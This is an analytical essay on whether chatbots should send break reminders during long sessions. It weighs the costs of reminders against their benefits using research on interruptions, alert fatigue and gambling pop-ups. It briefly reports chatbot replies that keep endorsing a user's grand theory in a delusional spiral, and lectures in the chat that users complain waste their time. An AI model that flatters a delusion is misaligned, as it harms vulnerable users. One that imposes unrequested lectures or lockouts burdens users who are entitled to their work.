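Game Developer's *Programmer, Interrupted* reports that programmers take 10 to 15 minutes to start editing code when they resume work after an interruption. The article draws on about 10,000 recorded programming sessions, apparently almost the same recordings that Parnin and Rugaber analysed in more detail in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*. In that analysis of 85 programmers, the first edit came within a minute in only 10% of sessions that included any editing, and after more than half an hour in about 30%.

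Those delays followed real breaks, since the researchers started a new session only after at least 15 minutes without activity in the programming software. The recordings don't show why people stopped. They also don't show how much of the delay the break caused, because programmers often read and test code before changing it. When people went back to the last block of code they had edited, they started within a minute 35% of the time. Laboratory experiments, which Parnin and Rugaber also discuss, measured delays in seconds.

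The programmer therefore probably loses no more than a minute when she dismisses a reminder. If she takes the break, she may spend several minutes finding her place again, but she also gets to rest.

### Reminders that people stop reading

Hospitals provide good evidence of what happens when most alarms are needless. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and doctors override most of the warnings. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* reports override rates of 49% to 96%. Many overrides are justified, so a high rate doesn't mean doctors are careless. But some overrides are followed by medication errors and serious harm.

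Override rates can also rise over time. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* describes a study of two large medical centres where doctors overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. One would expect this rise if people gradually stopped paying attention, although the alerts may also have changed over those nine years.

Researchers explain alert fatigue in different ways, with different implications for break reminders. If doctors ignore alerts because they have too much information and too little time, one reminder every three hours should do little harm. If repetition dulls their response to a particular alert, even a rare reminder could lose its effect over months. A programmer who works for five hours every Saturday would get 52 needless reminders a year from a three-hour alarm. If she later began losing sleep over her work, she might dismiss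 the next reminder out of habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes the same danger in medicine, where false alarms can lead doctors to override alerts automatically and miss the ones that matter.

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that one hospital's software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. Its precision was therefore about 8%, the same as that of the alarm restricted to personal talk in the earlier example, and more than four times that of the alarm based on length alone. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to be more selective. This cut alerts by 75%, and doctors accepted the new system more readily.

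Chatbot users would see far fewer reminders than those doctors saw alerts, so they would probably tire of them more slowly. The drug-allergy review adds that fatigue from one type of alert may spread to others. If that also happens with chatbots, a company shouldn't use the same pop-up to suggest a break and to offer crisis help, because people who have dismissed dozens of break reminders may dismiss the offer of help without noticing the difference.

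### Feeling judged

A reminder can also offend people, though there is little evidence of how often this happens. Reactions to Claude's bedtime remarks and Copilot's pop-up ranged from annoyance to enjoyment, but they come from people who chose to write about them.

More seriously, someone who thinks the chatbot suspects a mental illness might stop mentioning distress, or might move to a product with weaker safeguards. Both seem plausible, but nobody appears to have measured either. Hidden distress would be especially hard to detect, because a user who has stopped confiding can look the same in the logs as one who feels better. According to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025), OpenAI says it measures success by return visits rather than session length. Return visits would help the company notice people who leave, but not people who stay and confide less.

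The wording of a reminder probably matters a lot. At a precision of 1.8%, a message saying that the user seems too attached to the chatbot would be wrong for about 98% of the people who got it. ChatGPT avoids this problem by asking whether this is a good time for a break, which makes no claim about the user's health. Critical messages may also fail to help the people they are meant for. In one gambling study covered by *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, negative and self-evaluative pop-ups were associated with an increase in gambling.

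### Switching reminders off

People are well when they decide whether to keep reminders on, and every reminder they have seen by then may have been needless. Someone who turns reminders off loses nothing that day but may need one a year later.

There seem to be no published figures on how many chatbot users switch reminders off, so the size of this loss is a guess. In the million-user example, the alarm based on length sends 49,925 needless reminders in a week. Suppose that one in 100 of these reminders leads somebody to switch reminders off, that one in 50 of those people later comes to harm, and that a reminder would have helped 5% of those harmed. Then 499 people switch reminders off, 10 of them later come to harm, and an average of 0.5 people miss out on help. If the alarm's reminders help dozens of people that week, this loss is small by comparison.

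The loss would be larger if reminders were more annoying, or if the same switch also turned off more important warnings. If one reminder in ten led a user to turn reminders off, the average would rise to five people per week of reminders. A setting for fewer reminders would let annoyed users keep some protection.

### Whether reminders help anyone

Short breaks at work make people feel slightly better. *Give me a break!* pooled studies in which some participants took brief breaks and others didn't. Breaks increased vigour by 0.36 standard deviations and reduced fatigue by 0.35, with nine studies for each result. Across 15 studies, performance improved by 0.16 standard deviations, but the range of uncertainty included no effect.

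These results suggest that some healthy users would gain from a reminder if it got them to rest. They are weaker evidence about harmed users. A programmer who feels fresher after a ten-minute break may work even later into the night, so a reminder could get her to rest and still leave her with less sleep. The studies also tested breaks rather than reminders, and many people who see a reminder won't take a break.

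#### Pop-ups for gamblers

Gambling research comes closer to testing reminders themselves. Gambling machines and websites show messages during play about the time or money a person has spent, the odds of winning, or the option of taking a break. New Zealand requires gambling machines to interrupt continuous play at least every 30 minutes.

*The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 18 papers. Pop-ups changed behaviour by about half a standard deviation, which is usually considered a moderate effect. They had a slightly smaller effect, 0.41 standard deviations, on thinking, which included mistaken beliefs about gambling and how well people remembered the messages. The behavioural measures included betting speed, money spent and keeping to a limit as well as stopping, so the result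 doesn't show how many people quit when they saw a message.

The studies behind the average also differed widely. Most took place in laboratories, and seven of the 18 papers used university students. The effects were similar in the four real-world samples, but that is too few to rule out a difference. The later review that reported the increase in gambling covered nine studies of generic pop-ups and called the evidence mixed, because several of the studies found no benefit.

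Reminders may also have little effect on the people who most need them. In an experiment by Ginley and colleagues, which both reviews cover, players who saw warnings while winning made the fewest spins, but those who saw them while losing didn't slow down or play less. Similarly, a programmer who has just fixed her bug may find it easier to stop than a man who thinks he is about to make a mathematical breakthrough.

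Reminders that ask a question may work better than those that state facts. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* cites experiments in which messages asking players how long they had been playing, and whether they needed to think about a break, had more effect than messages that only gave information. ChatGPT's reminder also asks a question, which may help, but the increase in gambling after self-evaluative messages is a reason for doubt.

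The results are more encouraging when people have set the limit themselves. In one experiment with 59 students, a pop-up about a spending limit made players more likely to keep to it, but those players had already decided when to stop.

Very little is known about how long these effects last. Only two of the 18 papers included a follow-up, one after a week and the other after two weeks, which Bjørseth and colleagues considered too little to combine. A reminder that works for two weeks might not work after nearly a year.

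#### Evidence from chatbots

No published trial appears to have tested break reminders in a chatbot. OpenAI's figure on how teenagers respond to reminders can't substitute for a trial because it has no comparison group.

A trial could randomly assign chatbot users to no pop-up, a blank pop-up or a reminder. Caillon, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Warning Pop-Up Messages on the Gambling Behavior, Craving, and Cognitions*, used blank pop-ups as the control in a gambling trial. This control can separate the effect of the message from the effect of the interruption. The group without pop-ups would also show what harm the interruption does. The researchers would need to follow participants for months, ask about their sleep, and check whether those who closed one chat opened another ten minutes later.

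### The decision rule

A company can compare the costs and benefits of a reminder with a simple rule. It should send one when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the alarm's precision, the chance that a flagged user has come to harm. B is the average benefit of a reminder to harmed users, including those who ignore it, and C is the average cost to a healthy user. If only one harmed user in 20 benefits, B is a twentieth of what the reminder is worth to that person.

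Rearranging the rule gives the ratio that B and C have to reach:

B ÷ C > (1 − p) ÷ p

The alarm based on length has a precision of 1.8%, so B must be about 55 times C. Sending alerts only for personal talk raises precision to 8%, and B must then be about 12 times C. Adding a text signal raises precision to 46%, and B only has to be slightly larger than C.

If each of the 49,925 needless reminders takes a minute, together they take 832 hours. If 5% of the 900 harmed users benefit, the reminders help 45 people, which works out to about 18 hours of other people's time for each person helped. Using the 23-minute figure instead would raise the total to 19,346 hours, or about 430 for each person helped, so a company that misread that statistic could reject a reminder worth sending.

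Whether a reminder's benefit justifies 18 hours depends on what "help" means. Ending a delusional spiral like Allan Brooks's would easily justify it. But reminders seem more likely to get a tired person to bed an hour earlier, and 18 hours is a lot for one earlier night. It would be more reasonable if the reminder changed a habit that had cut into someone's sleep for months. The assumption that 5% of harmed users benefit is also untested.

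Adding up minutes in this way is also a choice. Some people would object that a minute lost by each of 50,000 users never amounts to a serious harm, however large the total. People who hold this view should be more willing to send the reminder than the rule suggests.

#### Why a lecture or a lockout is harder to justify

Stronger steps burden healthy users more, so they have to help a larger share of harmed users to be worthwhile. The table below shows the share of flagged harmed users each step would have to help to break even, assuming that helping one person is worth 100 hours of healthy users' time.

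| Step and assumed cost to each healthy user | Length alone (1.8% precision) | Personal talk only (8%) | Personal talk and text signal (46%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissible notice, 1 minute | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Lecture in the chat, 10 minutes | 9% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Lockout, 1 hour | 55% | 12% | 1% |

With an alarm based on length alone, a notice has to help about 8 of the 900 harmed users to break even, and a lecture has to help 83. The ten minutes assumed for a lecture include reading it, arguing with it and getting the chatbot back to work, all of which Claude users have complained about. A lockout has to help 499, more than half, and the assumed hour may understate the harm to someone with a deadline.

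A lockout might help more people than a notice would, because users can't click it away. It could also do harm. A frightened person who loses access at 2 a.m. might go to bed, phone a friend, open a different chatbot or have nobody to turn to. If the harm outweighs the benefit on average, B is negative and the lockout isn't justified at any level of precision. The hours in the table also don't include the insult of being locked out for no good reason.

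Under the same rule, reminders can be worth sending even when precision is very low. C is the net harm to healthy users, so it falls when they enjoy the pause or come back less tired. If a reminder does as much good as harm to the average healthy user, C is zero, and any average benefit to harmed users is enough to justify sending it. Because short breaks have small effects, C could be zero for a friendly notice, but this is much less likely for a lecture.

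B and C can also change over time. If reminders still take a minute every week but help half as many people after a few months, the time spent per person helped doubles to about 37 hours. A company that tested a reminder only in its first week would overestimate its value.

### Making needless reminders cheaper

A well-timed reminder is probably less disruptive. Mark told Gallup that people who work close to one another listen for a natural breaking point before they interrupt a colleague. Parnin and Rugaber note that someone who has just finished a subtask has less to remember when returning to work. A chatbot could therefore hold back a reminder until a programmer's tests pass or a student solves a problem. It could also show the reminder while the user waits for a coding agent to finish.

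Reading the text to find such a pause raises the same privacy problem as task labels. A simpler rule could wait until the user has stopped typing for two minutes. Either rule needs a limit on the wait, perhaps 20 minutes, because a role-play or a delusional spiral may never reach a natural end.

The form of the notice matters too. A small notice outside the conversation leaves the chatbot's replies unchanged, unlike the instructions that Anthropic adds to long conversations. It should also leave the user's half-written message and place on the page as they were. Parnin and Rugaber describe an experiment in which people took longer to resume a task because the mouse cursor had moved to a corner of the screen.

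A banner at the top of the chat, like Copilot's, probably interrupts people less than a pop-up they have to click through. People may also overlook it more easily, which would lower B. The change is still worthwhile if it cuts C by a larger proportion than it cuts B.

The software should remember when someone dismisses a reminder. If it repeated the message every half hour from the third hour on, it would interrupt the programmer four times before the end of her five-hour session, when once would be enough. The dismissal should eventually expire, though, because she may be well now and in trouble a few months later. The software could show the reminder again after a few weeks, or sooner if she starts working late several nights in a row.

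Users who choose their own limits, as they can with Claude's optional reminders, should get fewer reminders they consider needless. The gambling experiments also suggest that these users are more likely to act on the reminders they get. Since the people most in need may never choose a limit, a company could start everyone with a mild default reminder and let them change the interval.

A chatbot could also make it easier to take the break. DeLine and Parnin (2010), in *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, surveyed 371 programmers and found that they rely heavily on notes to suspend and resume work. The chatbot could offer to save a two-line note on which fix the programmer had just tried and what she meant to do next. It shouldn't offer this to everyone, because the man with the prime numbers doesn't need a note to help him resume his theory.

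Stronger steps should require stronger evidence. Length alone can justify a notice that takes seconds to dismiss. If someone has also been up late for several nights, the chatbot could ask how they are sleeping. If its replies keep endorsing a grand theory, the company could correct the replies and suggest a new chat without accusing the user of anything. Before the company restricts anyone's access, a trained person should read the conversation and consider what the user would do without the chatbot that night.
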